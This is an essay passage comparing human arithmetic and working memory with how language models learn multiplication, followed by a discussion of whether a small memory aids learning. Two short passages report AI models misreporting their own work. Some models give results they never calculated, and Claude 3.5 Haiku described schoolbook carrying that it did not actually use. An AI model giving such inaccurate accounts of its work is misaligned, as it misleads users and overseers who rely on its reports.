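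The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues in *The Number Sense* (1997) that people and many animals share a sense of approximate quantity. It lets them tell 10 dots from 20 at a glance about as easily as 50 from 100, but they cannot tell 50 from 51 this way. With this sense, people can reject 7 × 8 = 560 at once but cannot choose between 54 and 56, so they have to memorise the exact answer. Dehaene compares the task to learning that Charlie David works on Albert Bruno Avenue, Charlie George on Bruno Albert Avenue and George Ernie on Charlie Ernie Avenue. If A stands for 1, B for 2 and so on, the initials give 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 7 = 21 and 7 × 5 = 35. Because people search their memory by cues, they easily mix up facts built from the same few parts.

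The approximate sense of number could also contribute to the problem-size effect, because 8 and 9 feel more alike than 2 and 3. But people answer 5 × 9 and 8 × 8 faster than expected for problems of their size, so size alone can't explain the effect.

Psychologists still disagree about whether adults retrieve the answer to 2 + 3 from memory or count so quickly that they don't notice. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* argues for counting. People take longer over larger sums when both numbers are between 1 and 4, but this effect disappears for other problems with totals from 7 to 10, where Campbell's interference model predicts that it should continue. If the counting theory is right, even practised adults count to solve sums they seem simply to know.

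### What a longer multiplication requires

Few people memorise 47 × 68, so most have to break it into parts. One way is to start with 40 × 60 = 2,400 and add 40 × 8 = 320, which makes 2,720. Adding 7 × 60 = 420 makes 3,140, and adding 7 × 8 = 56 gives the answer, 3,196. Just before adding the 420, the person has to hold five things in mind, which is slightly more than working memory usually holds: the two original numbers, the running total of 2,720, the new product and their place in the procedure. Someone who saved all the adding for the end would have to hold four products as well as the original numbers.

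A good shortcut reduces the load. Since 68 is 70 − 2, 47 × 68 is also 3,290 − 94, which needs only two products. Zerah Colburn, a nineteenth-century American calculating prodigy, used shortcuts like this. The New York Review of Books recounts that when the Duke of Gloucester asked how he had multiplied 21,734 by 543 so fast, Colburn said he had noticed that 543 is three times 181, so he multiplied by three and then by 181. This takes ten single-digit products instead of the 15 in the ordinary method. Five are for multiplying by three and five are for the 8 in 181, because multiplying by 1 needs no work.

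Without a shortcut, the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. Two n-digit numbers require n² single-digit products. These fall into 2n − 1 columns, so adding up each column takes n² − (2n − 1) additions in all, and carrying between columns takes up to 2n − 2 more. The total is at most 2n² − 1 steps, which is seven for two-digit numbers and 31 for four-digit numbers. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get all 31 right only about 73 per cent of the time.

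The brain has 86 billion neurons, but people find mental arithmetic hard because most of that capacity is of no use for it. Recognising a friend in a crowd takes far more computation, and people do it in under a second, using neurons whose connections have adapted to recognising faces over years. Nobody can reassign those neurons to arithmetic for half a minute. For an unfamiliar series of exact steps, people have to use working memory and retrieve one fact at a time.

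The brain has enough neurons for fast arithmetic. A four-digit number fits into 14 binary digits, and a standard circuit for multiplying two such numbers needs about a thousand logic gates, the simple switching elements of a computer. Neurons are noisier than gates, but the brain has enough of them to use many in place of each gate. Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why we have not already evolved such a circuit also has a good answer. Our ancestors rarely needed the exact product of two large numbers, and people have had written numerals for only a few thousand years. Slow arithmetic is therefore one of the clearest design faults in human thinking.

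### Expert calculators

Some people calculate so much better than others that the limit isn't fixed. In 1980 the Indian performer Shakuntala Devi took 28 seconds to multiply two 13-digit numbers picked at random by a computing department in London. *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* (Warne, 2026) describes the psychologist Arthur Jensen's tests of her eight years later. She took six seconds on average to find cube roots, such as 395 for 61,629,875. Her reaction times in very simple tasks were ordinary for a student or an older adult. She could repeat back unusually many digits, which Jensen put down to her knowledge of numbers.

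Jensen concluded in 1990 that her skill depended on facts and procedures in long-term memory "rather than on any unusual basic capacities". Someone who has memorized a few cubes and a rule about last digits can find the cube root with hardly any calculation. The cube of 390 is about 59.3 million and the cube of 400 is 64 million, so the root must lie between 390 and 400. A whole number whose cube ends in 5 must itself end in 5, so the root is 395.

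The 13-digit multiplication had no such shortcut. The table compares it with the records of Zacharias Dase, a German mental calculator who performed across Europe in the 1840s. It counts 2n² − 1 steps for multiplying two n-digit numbers.

| Calculator | Digits in each number | Time | Steps | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dase | 8 | 54 seconds | 127 | 2.4 |
| Dase | 20 | 6 minutes | 799 | 2.2 |
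| Dase | 40 | 40 minutes | 3,199 | 1.3 |
| Dase | 100 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 19,999 | 0.6 |
| Devi | 13 | 28 seconds | 337 | 12.0 |

Devi was about five times as fast as Dase at his best. Steven Smith, who wrote a history of mental calculators, said her result "can only be described as unbelievable", but Warne considers it unusually well documented. A person who knew the products of all two-digit numbers could reduce the number of steps by treating a 13-digit number as seven chunks. This would cut 337 steps to 97, or about 3.5 per second, but the person would have to memorize nearly 5,000 products instead of 45. Nobody has shown that Devi did this, but it fits the kind of exchange Jensen's conclusion suggests, in which recall from long-term memory replaces some calculation.

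Dase slowed down as the numbers grew, probably because he was tired and had more digits to keep track of. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss said that a skilled person with pencil and paper could have done the 100-digit problem in about half the time. If so, much of Dase's effort went into remembering. Hunter (1962) recorded another expert turning fractions into decimals at about one digit a second. When asked for 1/57, the man gave 0.01754386, then stopped and blamed tiredness. He then corrected the final 6 to 59, explaining that he had begun to approximate.

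Experts can also change the form in which they hold numbers. Users of the mental abacus calculate by moving beads on an imagined frame. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four worth one, so a 7 is the five bead and two of the others. A champion in Japan used this method to add fifteen three-digit numbers in 1.7 seconds. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who used the technique, to find out how so many beads could fit into visual working memory. Their results suggest that the children stored each column as a unit, so a three-digit number would take three units instead of fifteen beads. The child only has to remember the running total. Talking while they calculated disturbed the trained children relatively little, which suggests that they were not relying on words.

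The mental abacus is another form of chunking, which gives people a better method of calculating without enlarging their working memory. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a three-year randomised trial with 204 children, aged five to seven at the start. Those who learned the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the controls, but the training did not improve their working memory or sharpen their sense of approximate quantity. Children who began with better spatial working memory benefited more from the lessons.

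### Does the advantage in arithmetic extend to reasoning?

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser suggests that machines could surpass us at general reasoning "by a similar margin" to the one they have in arithmetic. A person who takes one second for each of the 31 steps in multiplying two four-digit numbers needs about half a minute. A modern processor takes about a billionth of a second, so it is roughly 30 billion times as fast.

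Machines can outdo people at arithmetic by such a margin because arithmetic has a short, exact procedure that works for every pair of numbers. Once engineers had built this procedure into a circuit, every improvement in circuit speed made it faster. Human brains are also badly suited to arithmetic. Muehlhauser's inference holds only to the extent that the rest of reasoning resembles arithmetic.

Parts of reasoning do resemble mental arithmetic. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Many people guess a far higher figure, an error that a program applying Bayes' rule never makes. Checking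 each line of a proof in a formal language also consists of short, exact steps.

For other problems, an exact procedure exists but takes too long. A program can check whether a set of logical claims can all be true together by trying every combination of true and false for the statements they contain. With 30 statements there are about a billion combinations, which a computer can test in a second or so. With 100 statements it would need about 40 trillion years at the same speed. Cleverer methods often succeed much sooner, but nobody knows one that is always fast. A faster circuit helps far less here than in multiplication.

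Other parts of reasoning have no known procedure of this kind. A doctor has to decide which diseases are worth considering before any rule can calculate their probabilities. A scientist has to notice that an old theory might apply to a new case. This work draws on recognition and years of knowledge, for which the brain can use far more of its capacity than for multiplication. There is therefore less reason to expect people to be as bad at it as they are at arithmetic.

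The history of computing supports this distinction. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s but were still poor at general reasoning decades later. Some people also calculate well without reasoning well in general. Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) describe calendar calculators with below-average IQs who could quickly name the weekday for a given date. They also studied a man with a low IQ who could identify prime numbers. *A specific calculating ability* (1998) gives the method they thought he might use, which is to divide the number by every prime up to its square root and check for a remainder each time. For 211, the only primes to try are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. He could apply this short, exact procedure without being good at general reasoning.

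Machines may still far surpass people at reasoning, but their superiority at arithmetic is weak evidence that they will, because it comes largely from features of arithmetic that much of reasoning lacks.

### How language models learned arithmetic

A language model runs on processors that multiply accurately, billions of times for every word it produces, yet early models often got simple products wrong. Those multiplications run the network, but the network receives the digits in a question as pieces of text. To answer correctly, it has to learn arithmetic from examples. The brain likewise has vast processing capacity that it cannot apply directly to a sum.

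Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT got 55 per cent of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59 per cent. Accuracy fell towards zero on longer numbers. They described each problem as a graph of steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, writing 3 and carrying 6, then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. When they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it solved new problems of the sizes it had practised almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not fix the failures on larger problems.

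Dziri and colleagues also found that models learned to predict the easy parts of an answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both right without doing the whole multiplication. They concluded that models were matching patterns from their training and might be inherently limited at problems with many steps. Their percentages come from models that are now old, but their observation about first and last digits has proved useful.

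In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The method works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of between 88 and 97 is good enough. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human writing, and learned to do the calculation separately. This mix of a rough sense of size and a memorised table looks rather like Dehaene's account of how people calculate, though in the model the two work at the same time.

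Multiplication is harder because the middle digits of the answer depend on many single-digit products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind present language models, learning to multiply four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the networks got fewer than 1 per cent of the products right. They soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end, but never the four in between. The last digit depends on one of the 16 single-digit products, while the fourth from the end depends on ten, four in its own column and six that affect the carry into it.

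A network six times as deep did no better. But when Bai and colleagues also trained the small network to predict the running sum for each column, it learned to multiply perfectly. The small network was therefore already large enough, but ordinary training had failed to lead it to the method. Another team's model with two billion parameters reached 95 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, so such training doesn't always fail.

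*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication requires a network to connect distant digits. It argues that the distance appears only because people write numbers in a line. If the single-digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with just 321 parameters can multiply. The mental abacus similarly helps children by giving numbers a layout that suits the calculation. But the network's designer chose the grid because they already knew how multiplication works. A mind facing a new kind of problem would have to find the right layout itself, which may be most of the difficulty.

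### Writing out the steps

A network can also get the storage it lacks by writing. Before it answers, a language model can write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. For 47 × 68, it might write 2,400, then 2,720, then 3,140 and finally 3,196. Each number stays in the text, where the model can look back at it, so the network doesn't have to keep every partial result in its internal activity.

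Writing gives the model more steps in sequence as well as more storage, much as pen and paper do for people. A network with 100 layers can run at most 100 layers of computation in sequence for each token (a word or piece of a word). But it reads every token it has written before producing the next, so after 200 tokens the answer can depend on up to 20,000 layers in sequence.

With training, a network may no longer need to write the steps. Bai and colleagues also trained their small network on examples with written steps, removing a few more steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. This network got every four-digit product right. Its first layer worked out products of single digits and stored them at the positions of earlier symbols, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed. The network still stored intermediate results, but they were no longer visible in the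 text. Children make a similar change when they start to remember 4 × 6 instead of working it out.

The remaining danger is that errors accumulate, as Dziri and colleagues emphasised. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 13-digit multiplication with 337 steps would be correct only about 3 per cent of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step by less than one percentage point, to 99.99 per cent, would raise that figure to about 97 per cent. Yuntian Deng, a co-author of Bai's, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1, which writes long chains of thought, multiplied numbers of up to about nine digits fairly accurately, while the older GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Early in 2025 he found that o3-mini could manage about 13 digits, the length of Devi's numbers.

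Newer models can usually also run a calculator or write a short program. With a calculator, the length of the numbers hardly matters as long as the model copies them correctly. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using such tools. A 2026 model's score is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned unless the testers state whether it had tools.

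### Calculators for people and for models

People have calculators too, so the fairest comparison is between a person and a model that both use one. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a person presses ten keys, which takes about three seconds at three keys a second. A model might write 30 tokens to request the same calculation, which takes 0.3 seconds at 100 tokens a second. The model is about ten times as fast, far less than 30 billion times. Almost all the time goes into communicating with the calculator, so a faster calculator would barely help either of them.

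For large amounts of arithmetic, a person or a model can write a program that performs a billion multiplications. The model writes the program faster, but the computer takes just as long to run it for either. People can still mistype digits, and models sometimes copy them wrongly or report a result without having run the calculation. A rough estimate can catch many of these errors.

The worst errors happen before any calculation starts, when a person or a model fails to identify what needs calculating, and even a perfect calculator cannot prevent them. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent and later raises it by 20 per cent. Someone who assumes that the price is back where it started won't calculate anything, although it is now 4 per cent lower (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96).

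An engineered mind could have its largest advantage in the many small calculations that people skip. Someone weighing a medical decision or a business plan makes dozens of rough judgements of probability and size, and stopping to calculate each one would break their train of thought. A model can calculate while it reasons, and the result appears in the same text as its reasoning. If designers built exact arithmetic into the network, a mind could check every judgement of this kind as it made it. How much better it would reason depends on how many human mistakes come from careless estimates rather than from working on the wrong question.

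## Learning with a small memory

The most ambitious version of the trade-off reply is that a small memory helps people learn, because a learner who can't take in everything at once has to start with simple patterns. If so, giving a machine a much larger working memory might make it a worse learner.

### Why children learn languages better than adults

In 1990 the American psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they remember less of what they see and hear, an idea she called "less is more". Newport had studied deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had learned it from birth used its complex verbs most accurately, followed by those who had started between the ages of four and six, and then those who had started after twelve. A verb can combine several parts, such as a path of movement and a handshape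 that shows what kind of thing is moving. Late learners often used the whole sign as a fixed unit, even where some of its parts didn't fit.

Newport suggested that an adult remembers a whole sign and its whole meaning, and then has to work out which parts of the sign match which parts of the meaning. Suppose the sign and its meaning each have three parts. Each then has seven combinations (three single parts, three pairs and the full set), so an adult has 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairings to consider. A child who can retain only single parts has 3 × 3 = 9.

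This explanation is attractive but uncertain, because children differ from adults in many other ways. Their brains are still developing, they have fewer habits from another language, and they spend years surrounded by people who want to talk to them. There is also evidence that a better memory helps children. Susan Gathercole and Alan Baddeley found in 1989 that four-year-olds who were better at repeating made-up words knew more real words a year later. This is only a correlation, and it concerns vocabulary rather than grammar, but it is not what one would expect if remembering less generally helped.

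### Networks that started small

Jeffrey Elman reported a similar effect in a machine in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language that resembled English. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", the verb "see" has to agree with "boys", although "dogs" is closer. The network read one word at a time, and its only memory of earlier words was a copy of its internal activity from the previous step.

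When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed, sometimes making mistakes even when a verb came right after its noun. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually replaced them with complex ones. Since children hear complex sentences from the beginning, Elman then used the full language throughout and restricted the network's memory instead. He erased the memory after every third or fourth word at first, lengthened the interval in stages to six or seven words, and finally stopped erasing it. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network eventually predicted about as well as the one that had started with simple sentences.

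With a window of three or four words, the network could learn only from short sentences and fragments, where verbs are usually close to their nouns. So it learned to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural before it had to deal with long sentences. This order matters because a bad start can be hard to undo. Such a network learns by making many small changes to its connections, and it keeps no record of past examples that would let it go back and try a completely different solution.

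For the same reason, starting small can do harm. Elman describes a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. If the trainer withholds the case where both are on until late in training, the network learns to answer "yes" when at least one is on, and typically can't correct this when the missing case is added. Whether an early restriction helps depends on whether the examples it leaves point towards the right rule.

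Elman's successful network started with a limited memory that grew to full size during training. Even if we accept that this helped it learn, an engineer could copy the early restriction without limiting the finished system's memory.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers had trouble finding this benefit. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained 240 networks of the same design on similar languages. They trained half on simple sentences first and the other half on mostly complex sentences from the start. In the main tests, starting with simple sentences never produced better results, and overall it produced worse ones.

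Unlike Elman's, most of Rohde and Plaut's languages required nouns and verbs to make sense together, as they do in English, so that only dogs could bark and only people could take a dog for a walk. In "the dog who the boy walks barks", the word "walks" suggests that the earlier noun was a dog. The network can learn this short-range connection first and use it to learn the longer one between "dog" and "barks". Rohde and Plaut concluded that such networks naturally learn simple patterns before complex ones, without help from the trainer. They argued that starting with only simple sentences can lead a network to develop representations that it later has to rebuild.

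But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because starting small also failed in a language without these restrictions on meaning. Rohde and Plaut then used training settings close to Elman's, including a much higher learning rate and very small initial connections. Networks that started with the full language still did better, with an error of 0.088 compared with 0.107 for those that started small. Both errors were more than 20 times as large as the 0.0042 that networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. The settings had far more effect than the order of the sentences, so Elman's network may have failed on the full language because of how he trained it, not because it remembered too much.

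In their 1997 experiments, which varied the sentences but not the network's memory, Rohde and Plaut found a clear benefit in only one extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the inner clause had no connection with the noun it described. In a longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), they reported that limiting memory wasn't necessary either, and that both kinds of restriction became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

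People may still benefit from starting with simple examples. *Under what conditions can recursion be learned* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports that people learned artificial grammars with clauses inside other clauses better when they saw simple strings first. That supports teaching simple examples first, but a teacher can do the same for a pupil with a large memory.

### Small samples and strong correlations

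The psychologist Yaakov Kareev proposed that a small memory has a different benefit, helping people notice when two things are correlated. Someone who judges from memory can consider only a few cases at a time. In *Through a narrow window*, Kareev (1995) pointed out that a small sample is more likely to exaggerate a correlation than to understate it, and an exaggerated correlation is easier to notice.

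For example, suppose that 80 per cent of red berries and 20 per cent of green ones are sweet. If half of all berries are red, the correlation between colour and sweetness is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Someone tastes three red berries and three green ones. If all the red ones are sweet and none of the green ones are, the correlation in the sample is 1. If there is one exception, it is 0.71. One of these two results occurs about 66 per cent of the time, so a sample this small usually exaggerates the correlation. In a very large sample, exaggeration and understatement would be about equally likely.

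Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997) tested the idea on people in *Through a Narrow Window*. The first experiment, with 112 participants, compared people with larger and smaller working memories. In the second, 144 participants saw samples whose size the researchers controlled. People with smaller working memories in the first experiment, and those who saw smaller samples in the second, thought the correlation was stronger and made more accurate predictions.

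This surprising accuracy may have had a different cause. If 80 per cent of red berries are sweet, someone who always predicts "sweet" is right 80 per cent of the time, while someone who tries to match the pattern by predicting "sweet" for 80 per cent of them is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Later experiments suggested that people with less capacity did better because they were more inclined to always predict the more likely outcome. This put them at a disadvantage when the relationship reversed.

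Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson raised a more basic objection in 2005. Kareev had considered how often people detect a real correlation, but not how often they see one that isn't there. The table adds these false alarms to the berry example. Half the berries in each sample are red and half are green, and a person sees a pattern if the correlation between redness and sweetness in the sample is at least the value in the second column. For the false alarms, colour is unrelated to sweetness and half of all berries are sweet.

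| Berries tasted | Correlation needed | Real pattern noticed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 | 66% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 81% | 2% |

If both people wait for a correlation of 0.7, the one with six berries notices the real pattern more often, as Kareev predicted, but also has about 85 times as many false alarms. By accepting a weaker correlation, the person with 20 berries can notice the pattern more often than the person with six and still have fewer false alarms. The small sample therefore has an advantage only if people can't adjust their standard to the amount of evidence they have.

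In his reply, *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), Kareev argued that his conclusion holds once the harms and benefits of every outcome are taken into account, and that his critics had overlooked the difference between weak and strong correlations. Missing a useful pattern can be much worse than a false alarm, but someone in that position could keep the larger sample and lower their standard of evidence still further. Small samples do take less time to collect.

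Small samples are also unreliable. In about 10 per cent of the six-berry samples, the real pattern is absent or reversed. *Dysfunctional implications of narrow window theory* (2007) points out that people who rely on such samples will disagree widely about how strong a correlation is and which of several correlations is strongest. Relying on small samples therefore doesn't seem like a useful feature for a designer to copy.

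### When simple rules beat complex ones

A formula from statistics offers a more general reason why a limited learner might do better. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a learner's average prediction, taken over many possible samples of data, is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A simple method usually has more bias because it ignores some real differences, while a flexible method usually has more variance because it reacts to accidents in the data.

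Suppose a shop opens six days a week and expects 96 customers on each of the first three days and 104 on each of the other three. The actual number varies by chance, with a variance of 100. One shopkeeper predicts the overall average every day, which is wrong by 4, so the squared bias is 16. Another keeps a separate average for each day of the week, which has no bias. After two weeks, the overall average rests on 12 observations, so its variance is 100/12, or about 8. Each separate average rests on two, so its variance is 50. The expected squared error is therefore about 16 + 8 + 100 = 124 for the overall average and 0 + 50 + 100 = 150 for the separate averages. After 20 weeks, the figures are about 117 and 105, so the separate averages predict better.

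In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this formula to explain why simple rules of thumb can beat complicated statistical methods. One rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and looks at the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. To guess which of two German cities is larger, someone might first ask whether only one has a team in the top football league. Once a clue separates the options, take-the-best ignores the rest, which gives it some bias but keeps its variance low. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that it often predicted new cases better than much more elaborate methods, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

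Managers at one clothing retailer assumed that customers who hadn't bought anything for nine months wouldn't come back. This rule classified 83 per cent of customers correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a sophisticated statistical model. Examples like these show that using more information doesn't always produce better judgements.

But they don't show that a smaller memory would be better. The shopkeeper with 20 weeks of records can still use the simple method, and can test both methods on past weeks to see which predicts better. Someone who remembers only two weeks will do better with the simple method, but would do better still by remembering more.

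### Why very large networks can generalise

Because of the formula, many researchers once expected very large neural networks to learn badly. A network with more parameters than examples can fit all the random noise in its data, so its variance should be very high. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that this expectation often fails. As they made a model larger, its errors on new cases first fell and then rose, as the usual account predicts. The errors peaked when the model was just large enough to fit all its training examples exactly, then fell again as it grew further, often below their earlier low. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

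This is like drawing a curve through ten points. If the curve has ten adjustable numbers, or parameters, usually only one setting makes it pass through all the points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand parameters, countless settings fit, and common training methods tend to find one of the smoother curves, which usually predicts new points better. The formula is still correct, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's variance.

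In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger language models needed less text than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, did better than one with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took about the same amount of computation. A smaller model can therefore be the better choice when computation is limited, because it leaves more computation for processing data. This doesn't suggest that extra capacity makes a model learn less from the same data.

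Double descent is strong evidence against the general claim that more capacity harms learning. However, it concerns the parameters that store what a network has learned, which are closer to long-term memory than to working memory. Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, varied the two kinds of memory separately in networks like Elman's. He traced their limited ability to handle new sentences to overfitting in large networks. He got better results when he enlarged the part that held recent words but left its connections untrained, which gave the network a large short-term memory and a small long-term one. His networks therefore benefited from a larger working memory and from a limit on how much they could learn from chance patterns in their examples.

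### Language models with a fading memory

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested the old idea on transformers, which normally have access to every earlier word in a passage. They trained small models, with about 14 million parameters, on text that included a lot of transcribed speech and language for children. One version of the text had 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years, and another had 100 million, roughly the total by age 12.

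In some of the models, they made earlier words fade by multiplying the model's attention to each token by

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))^(1/(eα))

where d is how many tokens back the token is, n is the length of the passage the model can see, α sets how fast the memory fades, and e is about 2.718. The most recent E tokens form a buffer that doesn't fade. With α = 2, a token just beyond the buffer keeps most of its influence only in a very long passage. The factor is about 0.57 one hundredth of the way through the rest of the passage, 0.35 a tenth of the way and 0.12 halfway.

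Without the buffer, fading made the models slightly worse at predicting text. They made many spelling mistakes, because a word often consists of several tokens and the earlier ones were already fading. With a buffer of ten tokens, or about seven words, fading improved the predictions. Models trained on 10 million words gave the correct next token a probability about 1.4 per cent higher on average (for example, 0.507 instead of 0.500), and for those trained on 100 million words the gain was about 2 per cent. The models also became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller collection and 2.3 with the larger. These gains came mostly from rules that connect nearby words, such as subject-verb agreement.

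The improvement in prediction was about as small as the difference between two training runs of the same model with different random starting points. Thamma and Heilbron could detect it because they trained models in pairs, with the same starting point and the same order of examples. They added the buffer after the first version had failed, but this is less worrying because the benefit also appeared with the larger collection and with other settings. Fading also made the models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so it didn't make them more human in that respect.

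Thamma and Heilbron think the simplest explanation is that fading builds in a fact about language that an ordinary transformer has to learn from examples, which is that most of the words that matter to each other are close together. They expect the benefit to shrink when models are trained on billions or trillions of words, and they warn that it might not hold for novels, academic papers or computer code, where distant passages often matter. They also mention that fading might force a model to represent text more abstractly before the exact words disappear, but say their results can't settle whether it does.

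Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki came closer to Elman's experiment in 2025 by training language models whose memory began small and grew until nothing was lost. These models did better on a grammar test than models with a fixed memory limit or none. Thamma and Heilbron note that most of the improvement appeared late in training, when the limit had become much looser, and that the study didn't report how well the models predicted text in general. The early limit may have prepared the models for these late gains, as Elman thought, but the finished models clearly didn't need it. Several other teams have trained models on child-sized amounts of data, presenting simple text first, and found no consistent benefits.

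These experiments give the trade-off reply some support, because a model with perfect access to earlier words learned slightly less from a small amount of text than one with imperfect access. But the benefit of imperfect access depended on keeping the most recent words intact. A designer could also get that benefit by encouraging a model to concentrate on nearby words early in training and letting it use everything later.

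### How much data people and models need

People still learn language from far fewer words than the leading models do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) estimates that someone would have to talk continuously for over 5,000 years to produce the 400 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Later models have used much more. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the 100 million that a child hears by age 12.

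This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Qwen3 learned about a hundred languages as well as programming, law and medicine, and no twelve-year-old knows all that. A child also receives information that isn't in words. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 10 million bits per second, each eye would have sent the brain nearly 600 trillion bits in that time. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to about 1,150 trillion bits, roughly what two eyes would send. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak well, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

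Griffiths suggests that evolution prepared people to learn quickly, much as a developer trains a model on a large dataset before adapting it to a new task. A learner's inductive bias is everything other than data that influences its conclusions, and a good one can greatly reduce the data it needs. People also ask questions and choose what to look at, while a language model usually has to learn from whatever its developer provides.

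None of this requires a small memory. In one way people are very large learners, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have a few trillion parameters at most. A connection is not equivalent to a parameter, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute human efficiency to a lack of capacity. Kaplan's finding that larger models learn more from the same text also counts against that explanation.

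### Different minds or better minds

Griffiths argues that three limits shaped human intelligence. People have little time, since a whole life contains less than a million hours and they may have to recognise a tiger after seeing very few. They have limited computation, since each person has one brain of fixed size. Their communication is also limited, since nobody can copy what they know directly into another person's head. He explains much of what seems distinctive about human thinking as a result of these limits, an approach similar to the resource-rational analysis he developed with Falk Lieder.

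People have to learn quickly from a few examples because their time is limited, and they break problems into parts because their computation is limited. For example, computer calculations have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest people use about 50, but their method has recognisable stages, such as completing one side, and fits in a short booklet. People also need teaching, writing and perhaps language because their communication is limited. A machine that could copy its knowledge straight into another would have less use for any of these.

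Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may have a different "flavor" of intelligence. This is plausible and already fits some machines. He mentions expert Go players who found a program's moves alien because they couldn't see an immediate goal behind them. The program chose those moves to gain a small advantage many moves later.

Such machines could still be better at reasoning. The Go program won with strange moves. Griffiths doesn't deny this, and he notes that a machine will need human-like habits only when it faces human-like limits. A space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would have to learn from few examples and use its computation carefully, but a system in a large data centre often would not.

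Any mind that has to deal with new cases has a reason to look for general laws, whatever the size of its memory. Karpathy says that a poor memory forces people to find patterns. If so, a mind without that limit might be worse in one way, since an astronomer who could remember every position of every planet might not bother to look for a law of motion. But the astronomer couldn't use a list of past positions to predict the path of a newly discovered comet.

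A mind with a large memory can give less weight to some of what it remembers, but it has to be able to tell what to ignore. Thamma and Heilbron's ordinary models, which had only 10 million words to learn from, were slightly worse at this than models that simply forgot.

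## Language models with very large working stores

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens. GPT-3, in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens, or five pages. If a small working memory holds human reasoning back, a system with 2,500 pages available at once might show what happens without that limit.

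### Why a context window is not working memory

A context window is more like an open book than like working memory. A reader can look up any sentence in the book but can think about only a few of its ideas together. The context window determines what a model can look up, which the model does much faster than a reader turning pages. Working memory limits how many things a mind can combine in one step of thought, and a longer book doesn't raise that limit.

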